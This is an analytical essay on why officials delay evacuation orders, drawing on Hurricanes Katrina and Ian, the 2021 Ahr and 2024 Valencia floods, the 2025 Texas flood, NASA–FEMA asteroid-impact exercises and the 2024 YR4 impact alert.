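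A late evacuation order does the most harm to people who depend on others for transport, because the drivers are leaving too. More than 70,000 people were still in New Orleans when Hurricane Katrina arrived. The city's emergency plan had acknowledged that about 100,000 residents had no transport of their own. Once the order came, police and firefighters asked people to go to checkpoints, and buses took them only as far as the Superdome, a stadium inside the city. At least one nursing home could no longer find bus drivers.

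Neighboring Plaquemines Parish ordered everyone out at 9 am on Saturday, 45 hours before landfall. The sheriff estimated that 97% to 98% of residents left, and three people died in the parish. Officials credited the early order, but deputies also knocked on doors, and the parish is small and lies on exposed ground at the mouth of the Mississippi.

The committee's judgement that an earlier order would have saved lives relies on comparisons like this one and on testimony. Its members were mostly Republicans, because Democratic leaders had declined to take part, and both Blanco and Nagin were Democrats. Neither the basis for the judgement nor the committee's makeup affects the timings.

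### Lee County, 2022

Lee County, on Florida's south-west coast, had decided years earlier what level of flood risk would trigger an evacuation. Its emergency plan (Lee County, 2018) has a grid with water height along the top and probability down the side, and each cell shows which zones should leave. A 10% chance of six feet of water is enough to evacuate Zone A, which covers the barrier islands and lowest ground. A 10% chance of nine feet adds Zone B.

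Late on Sunday 25 September, the National Hurricane Center forecast a surge of 4 to 7 feet along Lee County's entire coast. On Monday, many areas of Cape Coral and Fort Myers had a 10% to 40% chance of a surge above 6 feet, and some had a chance of more than 9 feet, according to New York Times reporting quoted by PolitiFact. Neighbouring Charlotte County ordered people to leave that day, GBH (2022) reported. Lee County's managers considered an order but decided to wait and see how the forecast changed overnight.

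A New York Times story carried by The Japan Times (2022) called this an "apparent violation" of the county's strategy. After a seven-month investigation, the local station Fox 4 reported that the evacuation should have started at 11 pm on Sunday under the county's own plan. Lee County maintains in its *Hurricane Ian After-Action Report* (2023) that the timing matched its existing plans. The grid shows who should leave, but a note above it states that the chart does not address timing, which leaves room for both readings.

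It is easier to test whether people had time to get out. Evacuees should be off the roads before gales arrive, which the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Ian* estimates happened at about 11 pm on Tuesday. The first order therefore gave people 16 hours, although most accounts mention the 32 hours to landfall. Lee County Emergency Management's *Evacuation Clearance Times for Lee County Explained* (2015) gives the time needed to bring people to safety within the county. Those times use the 2010 census, and the population grew by 23% in the following decade, according to the plan that replaced the 2018 one (Lee County, 2024). The last column assumes that clearance times grew by the same percentage.

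| Order on Tuesday 27 September | Hours until gales | Published clearance time | Adjusted for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 am: Zone A, parts of B, mobile homes | 16 | 10–10.5 hours (Zone A) | 12–13 hours |
| 8:45 am: all of A and B | 14 | 13–14 hours | 16–17 hours |
| 1:45 pm: parts of C as well | 9 | 19–20 hours (all of Zone C) | 23–25 hours |

Zone A had just enough time if everyone started at once, Zone B had no margin, and Zone C had too little time. A later regional study, quoted in WUSF's *Did Lee County’s 'Just-in-Time' evacuation protocol for Hurricane Ian cost lives?* (2022), estimated that evacuating some 375,000 people in the county would take 36 hours. By that estimate, officials would have had to give the order by 11 am on Monday.

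In Lee County's defence, traffic ran freely on Tuesday and the shelters were less than a fifth full. People who set out could get through, so a lack of time probably did not trap most of those who stayed. An order on Monday would still have given them a night and a day to hear it, check it and change their minds. Of the 41 people who drowned in Hurricane Ian's surge, 36 were in the county.

### Floods with only hours to act

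On 14 July 2021, extreme rain fell on the hills above the Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine. Until then, the highest level measured at Altenahr was 3.71 metres. The state's environment agency forecast more than 5 metres in the afternoon, lowered its forecast to about 4 metres in the early evening, and raised it to nearly 7 metres before 8:30 pm. The gauge failed soon afterwards. After 10 pm, a police helicopter filmed people signalling from flooded houses. At about 11:10 pm, the district told people living within 50 metres of the river to leave. About three hours later, 12 residents of a home for disabled people drowned in Sinzig, near the river's mouth. The flood killed about 135 people in the valley.

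Many survivors had received no useful warning. Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021*, analysed an online survey of 1,315 people from the two affected states. The share who had received no warning was 35% in North Rhine-Westphalia and 29% in Rhineland-Palatinate, where the Ahr lies. Of those who were warned, 85% had not expected a very severe flood and 46% did not know how to protect themselves. If these last two figures hold for Rhineland-Palatinate alone, only about 38% of respondents there were warned and knew how to protect themselves, and about 11% were warned and expected a very severe flood. The survey reached only survivors who chose to answer, so the true figures may be worse.

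The district's chief executive, Jürgen Pföhler, had left subordinates to manage the emergency. Prosecutors in Koblenz found serious weaknesses in the district's disaster management but closed their case in April 2024 because they could not show, with enough certainty for a conviction, that a better response would have saved particular people. In the state parliament's inquiry, which finished that year, the governing parties held the district mainly responsible, while the opposition also blamed state ministers and agencies.

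Spain's weather agency issued a red warning for Valencia on 29 October 2024, before most people had left for work. The University of Valencia had already cancelled classes. But at about midday the regional president, Carlos Mazón, said the storm should ease by about 6 pm. The flow in the Poyo ravine, which runs through the suburbs south of the city, fell in the early afternoon and then rose enormously. The national river authority sent an email about the rise at 6:43 pm. The region sent its phone alert at 8:11 pm, after people had already drowned. About 230 people died in the province.

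Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the judge who led the criminal investigation, wrote that the alert was late and its content mistaken, and that the deaths, unlike the damage to property, could have been avoided. Her conclusions are not a verdict. The regional government says in its defence that the river authority sent it no message about the ravine for two and a half hours while the water rose. The authority answers that its gauge readings were online throughout and that warning the public is the region's job. Mazón spent much of the afternoon at a restaurant and reached the emergency centre after the alert went out. He resigned in November 2025.

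Officials had the least time to act in the Texas flood. The National Weather Service issued a flood watch on the afternoon of 3 July 2025 and a flash flood warning for Kerr County at 1:14 the next morning. At 4:22 am a firefighter asked the county's dispatchers to send a phone alert, and a dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. Some residents reported getting that alert about an hour later, and others after 10 am. The county's emergency coordinator told legislators that he had been ill and asleep until about 5:30 am. The flood killed more than 130 people in central Texas, including 27 campers and counsellors at one summer camp.

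### Why officials waited

Most of the officials in these cases were waiting for a clearer forecast. On Tuesday morning the Lee County manager, Roger Desjarlais, said the county had considered an order the day before, but the path was too uncertain. He told WINK News (2023) that he had also expected the surge to fall mainly on uninhabited parts of Zone A. An earlier remark shows a more basic mistake. WINK News' *Some in Lee County say they felt less informed about Ian* (2022) quotes him saying that the centre of the forecast cone, three or four days out, is "really the best place to be", because the storm never follows the forecast exactly. The forecast track will change, but it can move either way, so the centre is still the most likely place for the storm to hit. Officials in a town in the middle of an asteroid's risk corridor could make the same mistake.

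Officials were also concerned about cost. Until 2010 Lee County evacuated for a hurricane one category stronger than the one forecast. New surge maps then showed a near worst case, which made the zones larger and clearance slower, and the county switched to an approach it calls "Just In-Time". Its plan lists as an assumption that evacuating too many people can be as harmful as evacuating too few. The investigation by the non-profit Florida Center for Government Accountability, which WUSF carried, concludes that this approach may have contributed to the late order. The plan shows that the county wanted to avoid needless evacuations in general, but it doesn't show that cost decided the matter that Monday. The evidence on Nagin is also inconclusive. The House committee relied on news reports when it wrote that he was still asking city lawyers on Saturday afternoon whether New Orleans would be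 liable for businesses' lost revenue.

Fear of panic appears in the record only in passing. When he announced the order, Nagin said he did not want to create panic. This concern may have affected his tone more than his timing.

Several officials were unsure what they had the power to order. Jefferson Parish, which makes up much of greater New Orleans, never ordered a full evacuation because its president said he lacked the resources to enforce one. No other parish saw this as an obstacle, and officials in all three states agreed that they would not forcibly remove anyone from their home. Parishes called evacuations "precautionary", "voluntary", "recommended", "highly recommended" or "highly suggested" before they used the word "mandatory". In Valencia, the regional emergencies minister said afterwards that she had not known about the phone alert system until that evening.

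Some of the messages gave people little to act on. Valencia's alert told people to avoid travelling in the province, but it did not tell them to go upstairs or stay out of underground garages, where many people died. CNN (2022) reported that the day before Lee County's order, Desjarlais told nervous residents it was "okay to go now if you want". That left the decision to them, even though his own staff had better information.

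Finally, some people may never receive the message. In Texas, many people were asleep beside a river where phone reception was poor, and the summer camp did not allow girls to keep phones. Kerr County had discussed flood sirens for years, but some commissioners disliked the cost and the noise, and the state turned down the county's grant application.

### What the officials could not know

A forecast error that is small compared with the whole storm can be large for a single county. The National Hurricane Center's three-day forecasts for Hurricane Ian were off by about 205 km on average, compared with 169 km for storms in the previous five years, and were consistently too far west. Ian was moving almost parallel to the coast, so a slight change of heading moved the landfall point a long way.

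Hillsborough and Pinellas counties, around Tampa Bay, gave their first evacuation orders 17 and 13 hours before Lee County did, according to the Miami Herald, but the surge never reached them. Ian's winds instead pushed water out of the bay, to more than four feet below its usual low tide. If the storm had followed the earlier forecast, Tampa's officials would have looked prudent and hardly anyone would have asked why Lee County waited. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Evacuation orders, safety, and Florida’s hurricane culture*, John Renne, who studies evacuations at Florida Atlantic University, said Lee County's decision to wait seemed reasonable because more cars from the county could have clogged the highways if Ian had continued towards Tampa.

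Officials also remember evacuations that proved unnecessary. In Mississippi, officials ordered evacuations before Hurricanes Ivan in 2004 and Dennis in 2005, but both storms turned east. Officials there told the House committee that weariness and the cost of leaving again may have kept some people at home for Katrina. Alabama's leaders were criticized over the same two storms and responded with smaller evacuation zones. Daniel Noah, the forecaster who pressed Lee County to act, estimates that a fifth of the six million people who left before Hurricane Irma did not need to. He also said that nobody can plan for the worst case every time.

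Parliaments and courts seldom investigate a needless evacuation unless people die in it, so their inquiries, like famous eruptions, give a one-sided view of delay.

The defence of delay is weakest for the Ahr valley and Valencia. The danger was no longer uncertain by 8:30 pm in the Ahr valley, where the river was already rising past anything on record, or before 7 pm in Valencia, where floodwater was already in the streets. An alert telling people to climb to an upper floor would have done little harm if it had proved unnecessary.

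### What fixed rules have changed

The best evidence that a plan agreed in advance can save time comes from Louisiana. When Hurricane Ivan threatened in 2004, residents of the coastal parishes and New Orleans left at the same time and jammed the roads. The state then drew up a staged plan in which the southernmost parishes leave first, the metropolitan parishes follow, and police reverse inbound motorway lanes to carry outbound traffic. A year later, Katrina shifted towards Louisiana so suddenly that officials had to compress the schedule, but more than a million people still got out. The storms differed, but traffic moved much better on the same roads.

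The plan worked only for people with cars, and New Orleans later organised buses and trains for the rest. The mayor ordered an evacuation about a day and a half before Hurricane Gustav in 2008. Some 1.9 million people left southern Louisiana, about 18,000 of them on transport the city arranged. In 2021 Hurricane Ida strengthened so fast that the city no longer had the roughly three days it needed to reverse the motorways. The mayor ordered only people living outside the levees to leave, and told everyone else to leave voluntarily or prepare to stay. The levees held, and most of the city's deaths came from heat after the power failed. A staged plan therefore needs an alternative for when the forecast comes too late to carry it out.

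Lee County's grid shows that a threshold alone may change little. It set no deadline, and a manager could wait without explaining why. It was also hard to apply, because when an official orders people out at exactly a 10% chance of dangerous water, the water will not come nine times out of ten. The county's own review recommends telling residents, as a storm approaches, what would trigger an order and when. Officials might then find the threshold harder to ignore, since residents would notice, though no storm has yet clearly tested this.

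Other changes have cut out steps between the forecast and the public. In 2021 Japan abolished its "evacuation advisory", which many people had confused with an evacuation order, and kept only the order. In 2023 Germany introduced alerts that go to every phone in an area. The town of Comfort, downstream of Kerr County, had installed new sirens before the 2025 flood, and its volunteer firefighters sounded them that morning. Nobody died there, partly because of the sirens and partly because the water arrived hours later than it did upstream, and in daylight.

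A fixed rule would suit an asteroid better than any of these hazards, because its arrival time is known. Suppose a town takes 48 hours to clear and planners want a 12-hour margin. The rule could require the mayor to order everyone out 60 hours before impact unless astronomers have by then put the town's chance of being in the evacuation zone below 2%. Officials could wait for new observations until that hour, but after that they would have to justify not evacuating.

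With a threshold that low, though, nearly every town close to the line would evacuate unnecessarily, and officials in Lee County hesitated even when disaster was more likely. A government that wanted mayors to follow the rule would have to agree beforehand to pay for unnecessary evacuations and to defend those who ordered them.

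## Impact exercises and the 2024 YR4 alert

American officials have rehearsed an asteroid impact five times since 2013, and in January 2025 astronomers sent the United Nations the first real warning. No one had to evacuate, but the rehearsals and the warning are the only direct evidence of how the responsible institutions would handle a forecast impact.

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through what they would do as facilitators give them news of an imaginary emergency. This is a good way to find gaps in a plan, such as when nobody knows who orders the evacuation. Residents do not take part, so the exercise reveals little about what they would do. It can also make officials look better than they would in a real emergency, because they are not spending real money or facing angry voters. Their choices are stated intentions, like the answers people give about imagined hurricanes.

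### Six months' warning in North Carolina

In February 2022 NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran an exercise with more than 200 people, most of them firefighters, police officers, health workers and emergency managers in Winston-Salem, North Carolina. NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 4 After Action Report* (2022) describes what they learned at each stage.

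| Time before impact | Chance of impact | Area at risk | Estimated diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | A band round the globe that took in most of the mainland US | 40–440 m |
| 2 months | 100% | North-west North Carolina | 40–340 m |
| 6 days | 100% | Winston-Salem and the surrounding county | 70 m |

Six months before impact, the asteroid's size was so uncertain that the largest possible object would have released about 1,300 times as much energy as the smallest, assuming the same density. Two months before impact, the ratio was still about 600. By then everyone knew which corner of the state was in danger, but not how much of it to evacuate. The modellers gave an 85% chance of a blast strong enough to collapse most homes. The radius of that damage averaged 14 miles but could have reached 30, covering more than four times the area.

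Radar, which works only when an asteroid is close, gave the final size estimate six days before impact. Local participants were used to hurricanes and did not understand why they had to wait that long. With the Arecibo dish gone and the Goldstone dish under maintenance, the size of an asteroid on the same schedule in November 2026 might still have been uncertain at impact.

An exercise at the 2021 Planetary Defense Conference, an international meeting of specialists, had used a similar warning time. Its imaginary 105-metre asteroid, which strikes central Europe, is the one in Robertson and colleagues' calculations. Space agencies concluded that they could not launch a mission within six months, so the disaster managers on the conference's panels had only evacuation and shelter as options.

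### What local responders wanted to know

Participants in the North Carolina exercise discussed when people should evacuate and when they should shelter, but NASA records no proposed figure for an evacuation threshold. The damage maps were little help because they described damage to buildings, while local officials wanted estimates of deaths, injuries and blocked roads. Local officials also found the maps hard to read unless a scientist explained them.

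Some participants, especially at state and local level, did not understand why overpressure was dangerous. The notes record a belief that a "pressure wave doesn't sound so bad" and that leaving the windows open would be enough. The same report lists keeping windows open as an example of advice FEMA could give the public. If emergency managers misunderstood the danger, residents probably would too.

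In the scenario, the asteroid exploded about 8 miles up with 10 megatons of energy, and the pressure on the ground peaked at about 3.5 psi. On Robertson and colleagues' curves, that pressure would kill about 26% of people caught by surprise at the worst spot and about 0.1% of those in a good shelter. With hindsight, most people with a strong basement could have stayed. Officials could not have known that six days earlier, when the damage map still included a possible zone that nobody would survive.

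The responders expected a significant share of residents to refuse to leave, even if the governor made the order mandatory. This agrees with the hurricane surveys, in which about a third of people under an order stayed. But North Carolina's emergency managers know hurricanes well and were probably drawing on that experience, so their expectation is not independent evidence.

They were more worried about their own capacity. Local officials said that planning to move more than 100,000 people would be overwhelming, although the state's emergency centre thought the warning time was good compared with other disasters. Several problems were specific to an impact:

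- Care homes must have evacuation plans, but many would send residents to a sister site that might also be in the blast area.
- Hospitals tend to stay open until the last possible moment, and large ones take a long time to empty.
- State leaders did not know where to move their own operations while the impact point was still uncertain.
- Nobody could say when responsibility would pass from NASA to FEMA.

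The facilitators also tested how participants would handle a hoax. After the imaginary impact, a self-declared expert calling himself "T.X. Asteroid" claimed that the explosion had spread toxic material and that people would develop symptoms like those of radiation exposure. The local responders could not confidently dismiss this because their own questions included whether there was radiation. NASA's staff replied that meteorites are common and made of the same stuff as planets. Others pointed out that officials had said earlier in the exercise that nobody knew what the asteroid was made of.

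Participants agreed that NASA should speak for the government in the early stages, but they expected people to trust someone local, such as a fire chief, as the impact approached. They also thought people's first reaction would likely be to panic and flee. Research on past disasters provides little evidence of panic, but people outside the danger zone often leave early before hurricanes, so the worry about traffic was sound.

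### Fourteen years' warning

About 95 people attended the next exercise, held at a laboratory in Maryland in April 2024. For the first time, they included officials from other countries. In the scenario, an asteroid had a 72% chance of hitting the Earth on 12 July 2038. It was most likely 100 to 320 metres across, but could have been anything from 60 to 800. The risk corridor ran from the South Pacific across North America, Spain and Portugal, and North Africa to Saudi Arabia. An impact would affect between zero and 20 million people, with an average of about 270,000. Astronomers would not see the asteroid again for seven months.

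NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024) records that fourteen years of warning seemed long to some participants and short to others. FEMA works with far shorter warnings and would have to deal with other disasters in the meantime. Space agencies saw little time to spare, because a spacecraft takes years to build and can launch only when the orbits line up.

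Most participants wanted to send a probe to fly past the asteroid and measure it, which would cost \$200 million to \$400 million. Senior American officials predicted that Congress would probably not pay until the chance of impact reached 100%. One participant had a preferred course of action but expected that "Congress will tell us to wait".

This is an official's prediction about legislators, and no congressional office is on the list of participants. There was also a case for waiting, since new observations were only seven months away. But the experts warned that the new observations might still leave the probability between zero and 100%, and some launch dates would have passed by then. The cost-loss rule gives a threshold of 100% only if acting costs as much as the loss it would prevent, and a few hundred million dollars for a probe is very little compared with the destruction of a region.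 If legislators did demand certainty before paying for a probe, a mayor could hardly expect them to pay to evacuate a town with a 2% chance of being hit.

Any plan would also be hard to sustain. A fourteen-year warning covers at least three presidential terms and perhaps five administrations, and many of the officials taking part would have retired before the impact. Participants listed budget cycles, elections, staff turnover, newer emergencies and public weariness as threats. They suggested a small permanent team, and one familiar scientist to give regular updates. The European Space Agency's representative recommended reports that were "boring but consistent". The nearest real precedent is the Parkfield earthquake forecast. When researchers surveyed the surrounding towns a few years into that eight-year forecast, fewer than half the residents remembered when the earthquake was due.

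### An evacuation that depends on a deflection

In the long scenario, JPL, the NASA laboratory that calculates impact probabilities, expected to know the impact point to within about 10 km by 2028, and to within 1 km with radar. While space agencies tried to push the asteroid away, residents would then live for ten years in a town that astronomers had identified as the impact site, a difficulty that a short warning does not raise.

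The last chance to deflect the asteroid would come about two years before impact. The result would be clear within days if a spacecraft were there to observe it, and after about a month otherwise. Until then, governments would have a strong reason to delay any permanent move, and families would have reason to hope. Two years would be enough to evacuate a region, but only if officials had used the earlier years to find housing and decide who would pay for it.

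Some deflection methods, such as several successive collisions or a slow push, move the impact point across the map before it leaves the Earth. If the deflection only partly worked, the asteroid could hit another country instead, as specialists confirmed when a participant asked. Evacuation plans would therefore have to cover places along the path of the moving impact point as well as the original target.

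People watching online asked whether the government would offer insurance or buyouts in the threatened area, and whether foreigners already in the United States would get refugee status. NASA notes that nobody tried to answer. Iceland had begun buying homes in Grindavík weeks earlier, so there was already an example of a government buyout.

The long warning did have advantages. FEMA's representatives said they could use the time to update advice on shelters and change how they award grants, and they favoured stronger building codes. Basements and sturdier buildings would help protect people from tornadoes even if the asteroid missed. The 2025 conference exercise, held in South Africa, also used a long warning, with an imaginary asteroid due in 2041.

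### What plans exist

No country represented at the 2024 exercise described a disaster plan specifically for an asteroid impact, and most had no procedure for passing on an impact warning. The American participants thought this mattered less than it might seem, because the United States has a general disaster framework that sets out who commands, who supports and how federal help reaches a state. In the 2022 exercise, FEMA's staff said they would use it much as they do for a hurricane, by placing teams outside the danger area and declaring an emergency before the event. In 2024 they said they would apply the relevant parts of their existing policies.

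They are probably right about command and supplies. But a general framework does not cover how far from the impact point people should go, at what probability a governor should order an evacuation, or who should leave rather than shelter. Coastal counties worked out those answers for hurricanes years ago and drew them on maps. For an impact, someone would have to work them out while the estimate of the asteroid's size was still changing.

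Blast modelling has advanced further than evacuation planning. NASA's Ames Research Center supplied the damage estimates for both exercises, and in 2023 Robertson and colleagues there published evacuation and shelter limits. Yet in April 2024 a NASA representative said that a working group was still looking towards developing evacuation thresholds, and that NASA works out the effects while FEMA decides how to react. Setting a threshold doesn't fit wholly within either role, because it requires both a blast model and a judgement about acceptable risk.

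A similar gap exists between countries. IAWN issues warnings and SMPAG advises on space missions, but no equivalent body coordinates evacuation. Participants recommended finding a forum for this, perhaps within an existing UN office. The central European impact would send people across three borders, and the Nigerian one would involve at least three countries.

By 2024 NASA had addressed some of the gaps from 2022 by training more people to run the damage models and making its maps easier to read. It still had no better radar and had not developed its strategy against misinformation any further. After the 2024 exercise, news sites caused a small false alarm by running misleading headlines about its fictional asteroid, due in 2038.

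Both exercises began with a chance of impact above 70%, whereas most real alerts never get far past 1%. An official who had attended only exercises would have had no practice explaining a threat whose calculated probability was rising but which would probably be ruled out.

### From discovery to all-clear

Asteroid 2024 YR4 prompted a real alert in 2025. An ATLAS telescope in Chile had found it on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), Todd Borzych, then a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship at NASA, reconstructs what followed from 900 emails and interviews with 36 specialists.

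| Date | Event | Chance of impact on 22 December 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | Discovery | about 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | Large telescopes refine the orbit | 0.55% |
| 28 January | NASA notifies other US agencies | 1.2% |
| 29 January | IAWN notifies the UN | 1.3% |
| 18 February | Peak | 3.1% |
| 20 February | New observations shift the orbit away from the Earth | well below 1% |

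The figures are JPL's. Two European centres calculate the same probability independently and got different results, 2.8% and 2.3% at the peak. A few days before the warning, JPL had 0.5% while the European Space Agency had 0.99%, because the centres weighted the same observations differently. These differences hardly mattered for an asteroid eight years away, but they would if a law required a mayor to evacuate at 2% and one centre calculated 1.5% while another calculated 3%. Any such rule therefore has to specify whose figure counts.

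In mid-January, Davide Farnocchia of JPL told NASA there was a 70% chance that the impact probability would pass 1%. A rise can be likely even when the current probability already takes account of everything known. For example, a probability of 0.8% could have an 80% chance of rising to 1% and a 20% chance of falling to zero, and the average would still be 0.8%. Paul Chodas, who directs JPL's asteroid centre, thought the figure might reach 4% or 5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero". Officials can therefore tell the public beforehand that the number will probably go up, which might make the rise less alarming.

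After the all-clear, the James Webb Space Telescope measured the asteroid at about 60 metres, give or take 7. The earlier range of 40 to 90 metres had left the energy uncertain by a factor of about 11, even with the density known, and the new measurement reduced that factor to about two. A small chance remained that the asteroid would hit the Moon, until astronomers ruled that out in March 2026.

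### How the warning travelled

On 27 January all three centres agreed that 2024 YR4 had passed the 1% impact probability at which IAWN warns the UN. NASA emailed its leaders and other American agencies on the evening of the 28th, and the message included the sentence "This is not an exercise." IAWN wrote to the UN's space office on the evening of the 29th, and the office informed member states on the 30th.

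The procedure worked, as the participants of the 2022 exercise had predicted. It took about three days, although NASA had known for two weeks that the threshold was close. A new American administration had taken office on 20 January, and staff had to find out whom to notify. The delay mattered little because the possible impact was eight years away. For asteroids of 10 to 20 metres, however, the median warning in the Rubin simulation was only 12 days, so a three-day delay would use up a quarter of that time before any government had begun to plan. People would presumably hurry more if the impact were days away, but one official in 2022 described "extraordinary time delays" in approving public statements about objects in space and recommended agreeing the wording in advance.

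The system had an unplanned test on 8 January 2025, when wildfires near Los Angeles forced JPL's staff to leave and its servers to shut down for the first time in decades. 150 employees lost their homes. Farnocchia kept calculating from home in Idaho, and the European centres carried on as usual. One warning from the 2022 exercise was that the United States depended on too few people and machines for this work. An outside centre could have taken over the orbit calculations, but there was no comparable set of independent groups for the damage estimates.

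### What officials told the public

NASA said little at first, to avoid dramatising an impact probability that was likely to fall. The European Space Agency was "showered with media inquiries" and advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact also means a 99% chance of a miss. Over four weeks there were more than 75 news reports, and each of NASA's updates on X drew hundreds of thousands of views. These figures measure attention but don't show whether anyone along the corridor changed their plans.

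The agencies disagreed with some outsiders about showing where the asteroid might fall. IAWN's notice listed the regions under the corridor, but NASA declined to endorse anything more precise. Lindley Johnson, who had led its planetary defence office, asked other organisations to keep projected corridors off the internet for the time being. NASA reasoned that a map of the corridor leaves out the much larger region of space where the asteroid could pass harmlessly.

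That argument is reasonable for the public. Even when the overall chance of impact peaked at 3.1%, a given town on a 15,000 km corridor had only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of an impact within 25 km along the corridor. Emergency managers see it differently. A FEMA participant in the 2024 exercise said that they deal with uncertainty all the time, and would rather have some information now, along with the date when it will change, than wait for something better. Officials could meet both needs by publishing the corridor with that date and the odds for a single town. Withholding the corridor also risks leaving people to rely on unofficial maps, since anyone can draw one from the public orbit data.

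### Avoidable alarm and deferred plans

Better equipment might have ended the alert weeks earlier. Radar could have determined the orbit precisely while the asteroid was close, but by 29 December, when astronomers were just recognising the risk, it was too late to use Goldstone. Lance Benner, who runs JPL's radar research, told Borzych that a working Arecibo dish would probably have taken 2024 YR4 off the risk list early on. The observers who measure size and composition also missed the first days because no automatic alert reached them. NASA and IAWN have since tested such an alert on another asteroid. These improvements matter for evacuation because fewer long scares would help preserve trust.

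YR4 also met SMPAG's threshold for planning a space mission, which is a 1% chance of an impact within 50 years by an object larger than 50 metres. On 5 February the group decided that specific recommendations were premature and that it would reassess in April or May, when the asteroid would fade from view. This delay was much easier to defend than the one in Lee County, where officials waited despite a threshold and ran short of time. Three months were about 3% of the time left before the possible impact, and observations in those months were likely to settle whether the asteroid would hit Earth, as they did.

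If they had not, the next useful observations would have come in 2028, four years before the possible impact. Governments would have had to decide whether to spend money on an uncertain threat or wait, a decision that participants in the 2024 exercise expected Congress to put off.

Borzych interviewed astronomers, engineers, and American and European officials, but nobody responsible for civil protection in the African and South American countries under the corridor. He traces the warning as far as the circular to UN member states. Governments would still have had to turn that circular into advice for their towns, which none had reason to do in 2025.
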